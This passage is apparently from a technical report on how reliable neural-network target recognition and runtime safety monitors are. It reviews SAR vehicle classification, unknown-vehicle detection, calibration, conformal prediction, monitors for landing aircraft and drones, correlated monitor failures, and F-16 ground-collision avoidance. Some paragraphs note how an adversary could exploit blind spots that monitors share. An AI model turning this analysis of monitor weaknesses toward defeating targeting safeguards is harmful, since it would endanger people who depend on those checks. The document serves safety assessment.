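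### Held-out vehicles, digits and noise

The most informative MSTAR experiment on unknown vehicles comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) describes a classifier designed to need only a few labelled images of each vehicle type. Inkawhich first trained a network to learn general features of radar images from about 100,000 unlabelled examples, 90% of them of ships and none from MSTAR. He then trained a small classifier on top of this network with up to 25 labelled images of each vehicle type.

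For the unknown test, he randomly chose seven of the ten MSTAR types for the classifier's list and held out the other three. He also tested the classifier on handwritten digits, random noise and simulated radar pictures of other vehicles. One version of the classifier had ordinary training, and the other used the unlabelled ship images as outliers. For both versions, he divided the logits by a constant and used the largest softmax probability as the score. The results below are averages over 250 runs with 25 pictures per type.

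| Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles (three backgrounds) | 52.5–68.3% | 87.2–97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

The classifier with ordinary training was usually more confident about digits and noise than about real vehicles from its own list. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves it unexplained. Outlier exposure fixed the problem almost completely, although the outliers included neither digits nor noise. However, it added only 2.3 points for the held-out military vehicles, which are the unknowns that matter in targeting because a radar is likely to encounter them.

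A detector with an AUROC of 84% still misses many unlisted vehicles. If the scores of listed and unlisted vehicles both follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that accepts 95% of listed vehicles would also accept about 59% of the held-out ones, compared with about 21% for digits and 2% for noise. These are rough estimates, because the real score distributions are surely less tidy. If 50 of 1,000 pictures show unlisted vehicles, the detector would flag about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 48 listed vehicles. The other 30 or so unlisted vehicles would go to the operator with a wrong name.

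More training data helps. The AUROC for held-out vehicles was only 56% with one picture per type, so a classifier trained on hundreds of pictures per type might do considerably better than 84%. But the backgrounds may have inflated the 84%. A classifier can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the terrain alone, so a detector may recognise a held-out type partly by the unfamiliar ground around it, and it would lose this clue if listed and unlisted vehicles stood in the same field. Inkawhich cropped his pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes much of the terrain, so the effect is probably smaller in his test than in others.

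His last experiment also tested listed vehicles from a new angle, using pictures taken at 17° for training and 30° for testing. The scores of the listed vehicles fell until they overlapped heavily with those of the held-out types. A threshold strict enough to stop unlisted vehicles would also reject most listed vehicles at the new angle. In a separate test with four vehicle types, the classifier was still right on 81% of the pictures from 30°, so it would have identified many of the rejected vehicles correctly.

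Results also depend heavily on which vehicles are held out. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five MSTAR types and treated the other five as unknown. The largest softmax probability separated the two groups well. When they swapped the groups, the separation was much worse, even though they chose the best threshold with full knowledge of the test data. A good result on one set of unknown vehicles is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

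Distance has a similar effect on ordinary and thermal cameras. A distant vehicle covers few pixels, and no scoring method can restore the missing detail. Safaei and colleagues tested pictures of eight civilian and military vehicle types, treating five as known types and three as unknowns. Between 1,000 and 3,000 metres, the AUROC of the softmax score fell from 96.1% to 89.7% with ordinary cameras and from 94.3% to 86.1% with thermal cameras. They then added a separate yes-or-no classifier for each vehicle type, which checks the main classifier's answer and can reject it. This raised the AUROC at 1,000 metres to 98.6% with ordinary cameras and 96.3% with thermal cameras, but at 3,000 metres the gain on thermal images was only about 1.5 points.

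### Gaps in the reference library

Shaya's second set of experiments, from 2026, tested networks without any detector on the newer civilian dataset, whose images were taken at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya kept the amount of training data constant and varied the angles. Networks trained on a single angle were right 83–89% of the time at that angle. Over all combinations, average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. In the standard MSTAR test, the training and test angles differ by only 2°.

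Shaya then simulated an incomplete reference library. Thirty vehicle types had training pictures at both 15° and 60°, and ten had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network correctly identified 68.6% of pictures of the thirty types but only 9.0% of pictures of the other ten. Accuracy had been 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training pictures at 60°, so filling in most of the library lowered accuracy for the types still missing. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of a 60° picture as a sign that it shows one of the thirty. The network labeled 89.5% of the pictures of the other ten as one of the thirty, compared with about 75% expected from random guessing.

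A user who saw the 68.6% might reasonably think the network worked at this angle. Shaya writes that such gaps produce "confident" misidentifications, but he reports no confidence scores and did not test a detector, so one of the scores above might have caught some of them. The ten types were also on the network's list, unlike a vehicle of an unknown type.

His proposed remedy uses the radar's angle, which is always known, instead of a score. Software can compare that angle with the angle of the nearest library picture of each candidate type and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This is a simple form of operational design domain monitor. It would have to be strict, because a 15° gap already reduced accuracy so much. Shaya's data cannot show how strict, because they include no smaller gaps.

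### Calibration and the Air Force test

A softmax probability looks like a statement about accuracy, but it is only as good as its calibration. Temperature scaling is a common way to improve it. Engineers divide all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{e^{f_1/T} + e^{f_2/T} + \cdots + e^{f_K/T}}$$

They choose $T$ so that the resulting probabilities match the classifier's actual accuracy on labelled pictures it did not train on. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 94% to 74%. The order of the types stays the same, so the label does too. (Inkawhich also divided by a temperature, but he chose the value to improve the detection of unknowns.)

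This method's weakness is that it uses the same $T$ for every image. A single value can correct a classifier that is overconfident by a similar amount on all images, but if the classifier is accurate on side views and very inaccurate on overhead views, a temperature that engineers chose using side views will leave it badly overconfident on overhead ones.

This may have happened in the 2021 US Air Force test, in which the target recogniser reported 90% confidence on near-vertical views but was right on only about 25% of them. If it was right on about 90% of the oblique views, its confidence was well calibrated for those and stayed the same when the view changed. This is a guess, because Defense One doesn't give its accuracy on the oblique views. The article also doesn't name the type of sensor.

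Major General Simpson, who described the test, said that the false confidence worried him more than the low accuracy. He didn't think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. The obvious remedy is more varied training data, but Defense One notes that this is harder for the military to get than for makers of self-driving cars, who can film pedestrians from any angle. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much rarer. Developers increasingly use artificial images instead, which again raises the question of whether test data resemble real-world data.

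Calibration and detection of unknowns are also different properties. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) measured both, along with three other properties, in more than 500 models. The five were largely independent, so a buyer who sees evidence of good calibration shouldn't assume good detection of unknowns, or vice versa.

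### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier. It gives a set of labels instead of a single label, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

Suppose engineers want sets that contain the correct type 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled pictures that the classifier has not trained on. For each one, they compute an error score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type. They use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, the set for a new picture contains every type with a probability of at least 20%.

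For example, if a new picture gets 55% for the T-62, 35% for the T-72 and less than 10% for everything else, the answer is "T-62 or T-72". If it gets 97% for the T-72, the set contains only the T-72. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023) describes the same pattern in pictures of plants, where a difficult image can produce a set containing every class. Such a set means "unknown". If seven types get about 14% each, this cutoff instead produces an empty set, which a system could also treat as "unknown".

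The guarantee is

$$P\left(\text{the set contains the correct type}\right) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate, here 10%. The proof is short. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%. The technical name for this assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the 100 pictures carries no information. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) stresses that the guarantee lasts only as long as the assumption holds.

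In targeting, the assumption fails in the cases that matter, when a new angle, landscape or vehicle makes the latest picture different from the calibration pictures. If the vehicle is not on the system's list, the set can't contain the right answer. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average, so a system could meet it by being right on 95% of tanks and 60% of trucks, if tanks were common enough.

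A variant called adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict collisions of small self-driving cars. After each prediction, the method adjusts the error rate it uses:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the steps. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, one miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over a long run the actual error rate must approach 10%, no matter how the data change.

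The method needs feedback on its predictions to adjust. In driving, that feedback comes within seconds, when a predicted collision does or doesn't happen, but an analyst may never learn whether the truck was a launcher. The guarantee is also loose until the method has made many predictions. With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, the error rate after $T$ predictions can differ from 10% by up to $19/T$, which is 19 percentage points after 100 predictions and about 2 after 1,000. A monitor's error rate could therefore be well above 10% in the first week of a war without violating the guarantee.

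### When an unfamiliar picture is not an error

These scores all measure how unusual or ambiguous an image is, but the operator wants to know whether the label is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the scores do not properly measure unfamiliarity either, because confidence-based methods measure uncertainty and feature-based methods measure distance from the training examples. A blurred image of a T-72 that could also be a T-62 gets a low softmax score, although both tanks are among the classifier's known classes. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and outlier exposure do not remove the mismatch.

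A model can classify a radar image correctly even when the image is unlike those in its reference set. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured how far the internal features of radar images lay from those of a reference set, with a cutoff that flagged only about 1% to 2% of the reference images. Four selected models flagged between 45% and 94% of a set of simulated vehicle images, and two of them flagged 25% to 33% of a set of real MSTAR images. The models still classified both sets very well on average. If a model flags nine images in ten but labels most of them correctly, most of its flags are false alarms when used as warnings of error.

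Lin and colleagues make the same point with the classic control problem of keeping a pole upright on a cart. They changed the pole's length and weight and the strength of gravity. The movements quickly became very unlike those in training, but for many settings the simple controller still kept the pole up. They conclude that a monitor should predict the harm itself, such as a collision. That works well for cars, where software can calculate the distance to an obstacle, but a target label offers no comparable quantity to measure before the strike.

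Safety engineers have a reasonable answer to this criticism. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that every claim about a system's safety depends on the conditions in which it will operate. The classifier may still correctly label a picture from outside those conditions, but the tests that showed it to be accurate no longer apply. An alarm then indicates that the classifier hasn't been tested on such pictures, which is useful to an officer even if most of the labels are correct. Whether it is worth the false alarms depends on how long the officer can wait.

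The "unknown" answer does not help with errors on pictures that resemble the training data. Hodge and colleagues distinguish situations for which developers had too little data from situations that were in the data but the model failed to learn. Their example of the second is a traffic sign that a detector never learned because its developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. A picture of that sign would resemble the training pictures, so a distance-based score would probably not flag it. In radar, mistaking a T-62 for a T-72 at an ordinary angle is the same kind of error.

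No detector can learn to catch every kind of unknown from listed vehicles alone. If a detector accepts 95% of the pictures of listed vehicles, there could always be an unlisted vehicle whose pictures all fall within the range it accepts, and it would miss every one of them. More data about the listed vehicles would not change this. Learning to detect unknowns requires some assumption about what they look like, for example that their pictures never overlap with those of listed vehicles. If they do overlap, even a perfect detector has to let some unknowns through or reject some listed vehicles. Outlier exposure makes such an assumption through the example unknowns used in training, and the modest gain on held-out military vehicles suggests that pictures of ships were not very good examples. Deliberate deception also defeats many detectors, and Corso and colleagues note that no known method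 fully defends a model against manipulated inputs.

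## Three kinds of monitor compared on a landing aircraft

A targeting system could use monitors that detect unfamiliar pictures, check the flight conditions, and check the model's internal behaviour. Armed forces seldom publish tests that compare such monitors on weapon components, but civil aviation researchers publish comparisons for a similar task. A neural network has to find one type of object in pictures from a moving aircraft, and a pilot or autopilot acts on the answer within seconds.

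### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each of their three kinds and tested them on a model that finds the runway during a landing. The model, YOLOv5-n, is a small neural network that draws a box around each object it detects. It learned from synthetic pictures from Google Earth Studio. About 64% of the 12,212 available training pictures were inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the team discarded the rest. They trained the model on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways, used five other runways for tuning and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 more. Because the test runways were new to the model, it could not simply recognise them from training.

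Each test picture contained one runway. The team counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true box. The overlap had to be at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures.

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a "landing cone". The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centre line, and its roll, pitch and yaw must be within set limits. The written ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset has no weather information.

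The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the grey levels are). It rejects the picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures, with a cutoff of, for example, 1%. This monitor doesn't use the model, whereas the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores for radar pictures do, so Dario and colleagues would class those scores as out-of-model-scope monitors.

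The team's own out-of-model-scope monitor uses the values in the model's last layer before the output. The team collected these values for all correct detections in the training pictures, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each value within each group. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values don't fit the ranges of any group.

Three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) describe the results. The safety gain (SG) is the share of all pictures on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm. The residual hazard (RH) is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer. The availability cost (AC) is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects the answer. The two error rates of a monitor follow from these:

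$$\text{missed-error rate} = \frac{RH}{SG + RH} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{AC}{1 - SG - RH}$$

For the ODD monitor, they are 0.156/0.202, or 77%, and 0.159/0.798, or 20%. The table converts the results to numbers per 1,000 pictures.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
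| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 21% |
| ODD + out-of-model-scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 27% |
| OOD + out-of-model-scope | 71 | 131 | 202 | 26% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other but reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

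The model is wrong on 20% of all pictures, so if a monitor rejected pictures at random, 20% of its alarms would be justified. The ODD and OOD monitors reached 22% and 21%, which is too close to chance for a test of this size to show that they work on ordinary pictures. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance. Among the pictures that passed all three monitors, the model was still wrong on 17.7%. Using all three would take away two in five of the pilot's pictures and lower the error rate by only 2.5 points.

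The ODD monitor did so badly because the model was wrong almost as often inside the landing cone (20% of pictures) as outside it (22%). The cone's limits may still be right for the aircraft, but they do little to predict where the model fails.

### The errors that no monitor caught

About 105 errors per 1,000 pictures passed all three monitors. The aircraft was inside the cone, the picture had ordinary brightness and texture, and the model's internal values looked normal. Dario and colleagues do not break these errors down, but their other figures give a clue. The model found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were right. That means about 484 missed runways and 260 wrong boxes in the whole test, so in at least 224 pictures the model drew no box at all. These are about half of its errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor examines the values behind each box, so it presumably has nothing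 to examine when there is no box. (The published figures don't quite fit together. If the model missed 21.9% of the runways, it should have been wrong on at least 21.9% of the pictures.)

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" more narrowly, for cases where the model's internal representation of the picture lacks the features that the final calculation relies on. The system should then discard the answer, even if the picture looks normal and the model is confident. This kind of monitor depends on engineers first identifying those features correctly.

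In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test pictures with too much brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not notice any of this. The results per 1,000 pictures at medium strength were:

| Damage | Errors | Caught by OOD | Caught by out-of-model-scope | Missed by both | Correct answers rejected by OOD |
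|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 451 | 446 | 128 | 5 | 537 of 549 |
| Defocus blur | 421 | 421 | 94 | 0 | 579 of 579 |
| Fog | 261 | 199 | 57 | 50 | 587 of 739 |
| Frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 62 | 275 | 134 of 614 |
| Noise | 600 | 600 | 37 | 0 | 400 of 400 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under defocus blur and noise because it rejected every picture. This is reasonable if a camera is broken, but in fog the model was still right on 74% of the pictures, and the monitor rejected most of those too. Both monitors usually missed frosted blur, which looks like the view through frosted glass, presumably because it scrambles a picture's details without much changing its overall brightness or amount of edges.

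The out-of-model-scope monitor was the best of the three on undamaged pictures but nearly useless on noisy ones. At the highest noise level, the model was wrong on 816 of 1,000 pictures, and the monitor caught 47 of those errors. It flagged 13% of the pictures, only slightly more than the 11% it flagged when they were undamaged. A monitor that relies on the model's internal values can fail when the model does. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out damaged pictures first and using this monitor on the rest.

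### People on a landing site

An ODD monitor is much more useful when the model actually fails outside the limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of this kind by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing site. A network called YOLOv7-tiny searched images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people, and the test used mannequins in their place.

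The monitor consisted of four sub-monitors, each with a simple rule:

- The drone had to be 20 to 50 metres above the ground. Satellite positioning doesn't measure this height directly, so the software subtracted the height of the terrain, which it took from a map.
- Its speed could be at most 10 metres per second, because motion blurs the picture.
- The camera could tilt by at most 10°, since people look different from the side.
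- The drone had to stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around parts of the airfield. This kept the background similar to the one the engineers had planned for.

The engineers based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement. The drone could safely fly higher and faster than the ODD allowed, but the person detector should not be trusted outside it.

In October 2022, the team made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 pictures. They deliberately broke the rules on some flights, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. In a random sample of 587 pictures, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct. This improvement is much larger than in the runway test, but the team had chosen flights far outside the limits, and they do not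 report how many good detections the monitor would have discarded. Even inside the ODD, the network missed one person in eight, which is far too many for an automatic landing.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the flights within the ODD. Without this measure, the monitor would probably have missed the blur. The team had chosen the four measures after interviewing machine vision experts.

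The DLR monitor needed flight-controller software that was not yet stable and might have failed in the air, so the team installed a second flight controller for the monitor and left the first to fly the drone. This arrangement is a practical way to address the concern that kept data recorders off American Patriots in 1991. The monitor displayed its warnings on the operator's video and was not connected to the autopilot, so the test did not show what would happen if an alarm stopped a landing automatically.

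Torens, Schirmer and Durak, in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, propose that a system use the ODD of each sensor and model to decide which to rely on at the moment. A drone could then switch to another source of data instead of stopping when it leaves the conditions its camera is designed for.

### A monitor's score and the safety it adds

A monitor can catch more errors and still make the whole system less safe. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) measured this on a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A model labels every pixel of an image as road, building, tree and so on, and software ranks the possible landing spots. The monitor checks the spots in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is, which may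 be above a busy road.

The basic monitor runs the model again on a sharper picture of the landing spot. A stricter version also rejects spots where the model is uncertain between a safe and an unsafe label, and it repeats the analysis ten times with parts of the network switched off at random. Guerin and colleagues gave each landing spot a hazard score between 0 and 1 and measured how much each monitor lowered the score on average across 70 pictures.

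With undamaged pictures, the stricter monitor rejected 91% of the unsafe spots and the basic one 82%. But the stricter monitor also rejected 21% of the safe spots, compared with 10% for the basic one, and lowered the hazard slightly less (0.132 versus 0.144). When a simulated camera fault shifted some pixels, the stricter monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe spots and the basic one 70%, but the stricter monitor lowered the hazard by only 0.053, compared with 0.134 for the basic one. Each false alarm made the drone go to a worse spot or use its parachute. The stricter monitor also took about 36 seconds per picture, compared with two for the basic one, which matters in an emergency.

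Strict monitors aren't always worse, since one of the stricter versions added the most safety on pictures with altered brightness. Error rates alone aren't enough to predict whether a monitor will help, because that also depends on what the system does after an alarm. In targeting, it might use a second sensor, wait or choose a different target.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

Most designers who combine monitors let any one of them raise the alarm. An error then gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the first misses 100 of 1,000 errors and the second misses 10 of those 100, so the combined miss rate is 1%.

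Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 errors occur in fog, and that fog makes both monitors less reliable. Each misses 91 of the 100 errors in fog and only 9 of the other 900. Each still misses 100 in total, or 10%, so a test of either monitor alone would give the same result as before. But both monitors miss about 83 of the same errors, nearly all of them in fog. Adding the second monitor therefore reduces the miss rate from 10% to only 8.3%, instead of 1%.

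For two monitors with the same miss rate $m$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent monitors and 1 for monitors that miss exactly the same errors. In the fog example it is about 0.8. With $m = 10\%$, a correlation of only 0.1 already raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 1.9%. A negative correlation would lower it below 1%, so the best partner for a monitor is one that is good at the errors the first tends to miss.

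The three runway monitors were close to independent on undamaged pictures. Individually, they missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors. If they were independent, all three would miss 49% of the errors, and the measured figure was 52%. Monitors that raised alarms at random would also be independent, so this doesn't measure how well the monitors detect errors.

Engineers try to design monitors to be independent of the systems they check. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles from a French research programme with Airbus, Thales and other companies. One principle is that a monitor should not have a common mode of failure with the AI function it monitors. Liebherr-Aerospace, a German manufacturer of aircraft equipment, writes that detection is effective when it is sufficiently independent of the monitored item.

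Kaakai and Raffi also propose checking outputs over time. Their monitor would check the current output, look for oscillations in recent outputs and extrapolate the trend into the near future. They argue that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system but that a series might. They had tested only the check on the current output, using pictures of welds from a Renault factory. It caught 90% to 100% of the blurred or badly lit pictures, and 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. Repeated checks have the same problem with independence, since the model receives nearly the same picture a moment later and is likely to repeat its mistake.

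### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

The classic evidence on shared errors comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its advocates expected separate teams to make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on a simple targeting problem. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor.

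Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But on some cases, eight versions failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

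Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed on 0.07% of the cases on average, and a group of three failed on 0.004%, about one eighteenth as often. The groups' failure rate was more than 20 times the roughly 0.00015% expected if the versions had failed independently.

Algirdas Avižienis, the main advocate of N-version programming and a co-author of the taxonomy of faults and failures, and some of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs did test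 for independence and also rejected it. Its groups of three failed on 0.02% of cases, roughly twice the rate that independence predicts, so the size of the effect varies between projects.

One of the critics' objections is stronger for monitors than for voting. They held that a system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result has failed too. That is true of a system that must keep working, but a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, and it can do so when two wrong answers differ. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the control system disconnected when the programs disagreed. This method cannot detect two wrong answers when the output is yes or no, because they are always the same.

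Knight and Leveson also found that programs with seemingly unrelated mistakes, in different parts of the code, failed on the same inputs because those inputs were hard to handle correctly. As in the fog example, two teams can build their monitors without any contact and still have the same blind spot if some cases are hard for everyone. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models write them so cheaply. Versions from one model probably share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

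### From runways to targets

The ODD monitors could be used in targeting with few changes, because a military drone also measures its height, speed and camera angle. The two flight experiments suggest that engineers should measure the model's accuracy on both sides of each limit before relying on that limit. They should also test monitors together on the same errors, since separate miss rates do not show whether the monitors miss the same ones.

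The error rates measured on runways do not apply to a search for missile launchers. Runways have a standard shape and markings, and their positions are on file. The landing cone is defined relative to a known runway, and software could calculate where the runway should appear in the picture. It could not do this for a launcher that had recently moved. Every test picture also contained a runway, whereas most pictures from a launcher search contain no launcher, which leaves far more opportunities for false detections.

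A system should also respond differently to an unfamiliar object than to a blurred picture. Ferreira and colleagues advise that after detecting an object of an unknown type, a system should not count on getting a better answer later. If a picture of a truck is blurred, a drone can fly closer to get a clearer one, but if the model has no category for the vehicle, it will misidentify it in every closer picture too.

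Finally, the landing example leaves out deliberate deception, since nobody is trying to hide the runway from an airliner. Deception can defeat individual monitors, and it also undermines multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often they fail together. Fog affects some pictures by chance, but an opponent who finds a blind spot shared by two monitors can make most pictures fall into it.

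## Safety monitors on fighter aircraft flown by software

The three runway monitors together still missed about half of the model's errors, because a picture gives only indirect signs that a box is in the wrong place. An aircraft's path is much easier to monitor, because instruments measure its height, speed and attitude, and the equations of flight predict where it will go over the next few seconds. Engineers have used these measurements and predictions to build fighter monitors that can take control from a pilot, or from software that nobody can fully verify.

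### The Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor can overrule a complex, unverified component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common form, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, flies the aircraft, while a backup controller continuously works out a simple safe manoeuvre. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a limit, and if so, a switch replaces the primary controller's commands with the backup's.

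The safety argument depends only on the monitor, the backup and the switch, so developers can retrain the neural network without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the primary controller is safe, and see runtime assurance as a supplement to that evidence.

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states that obey the limit. It contains only the states from which the backup can keep obeying it. Engineers describe the safe set with a function $h$ of the state $x$, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a car at distance $d$ from the wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$,

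$$h(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \geq 0$$

A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop. If the car is two feet from the wall at that speed, $h$ is about −124 metres.

Each time the primary controller issues a command, the monitor calculates the state the car would be in at the next check. If $h$ would still be zero or positive, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the car brakes. A car that starts inside the safe set never leaves it, because every accepted command leads to another state in the set, and full braking from any of these states stops the car in time. This proof holds for any primary controller, even a network that always commands full acceleration, as long as the brakes work as the model predicts.

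Aircraft rarely have such a simple formula, so the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and checks that the path stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. Because a fighter can't stop as a car can, its backup might end in a circle that it can repeat.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, uses the Simplex design to prevent them, with the human pilot as the primary controller.

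The system locates the aircraft by GPS and inertial navigation and looks up the terrain ahead in a digital map. An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system reduces the terrain to a profile of the highest points and constantly recalculates the aircraft's recovery path. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the profile, the system flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

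For an aircraft whose wings are already level, basic physics gives the height lost in the pull-up. At constant speed $V$, dive angle $\gamma$ and a pull of $n$ g, the safe set is

$$h(x) = H - \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right) \geq 0$$

where $H$ is the height above the highest terrain ahead. The real system must also allow for the roll and for the time it takes the g-force to build up, which this formula ignores. At 400 knots and 5 g it gives the following heights.

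| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 140 m | 300 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 780 m |
| 90° | 960 m | 1,270 m |

The right-hand column matters because pilots dislike a system that acts too early. Engineers measure how early it acts by the "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used their reactions to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation isn't a nuisance. In a 60° dive, the simplified aircraft descends 270 metres in 1.5 seconds, so it should start its recovery between 780 and 510 metres above the terrain.

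The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Its main purpose comes last because it can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, or choose smaller buffers for low flying. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it depends on has failed. If the inertial navigation system were faulty, for example, a recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

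In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

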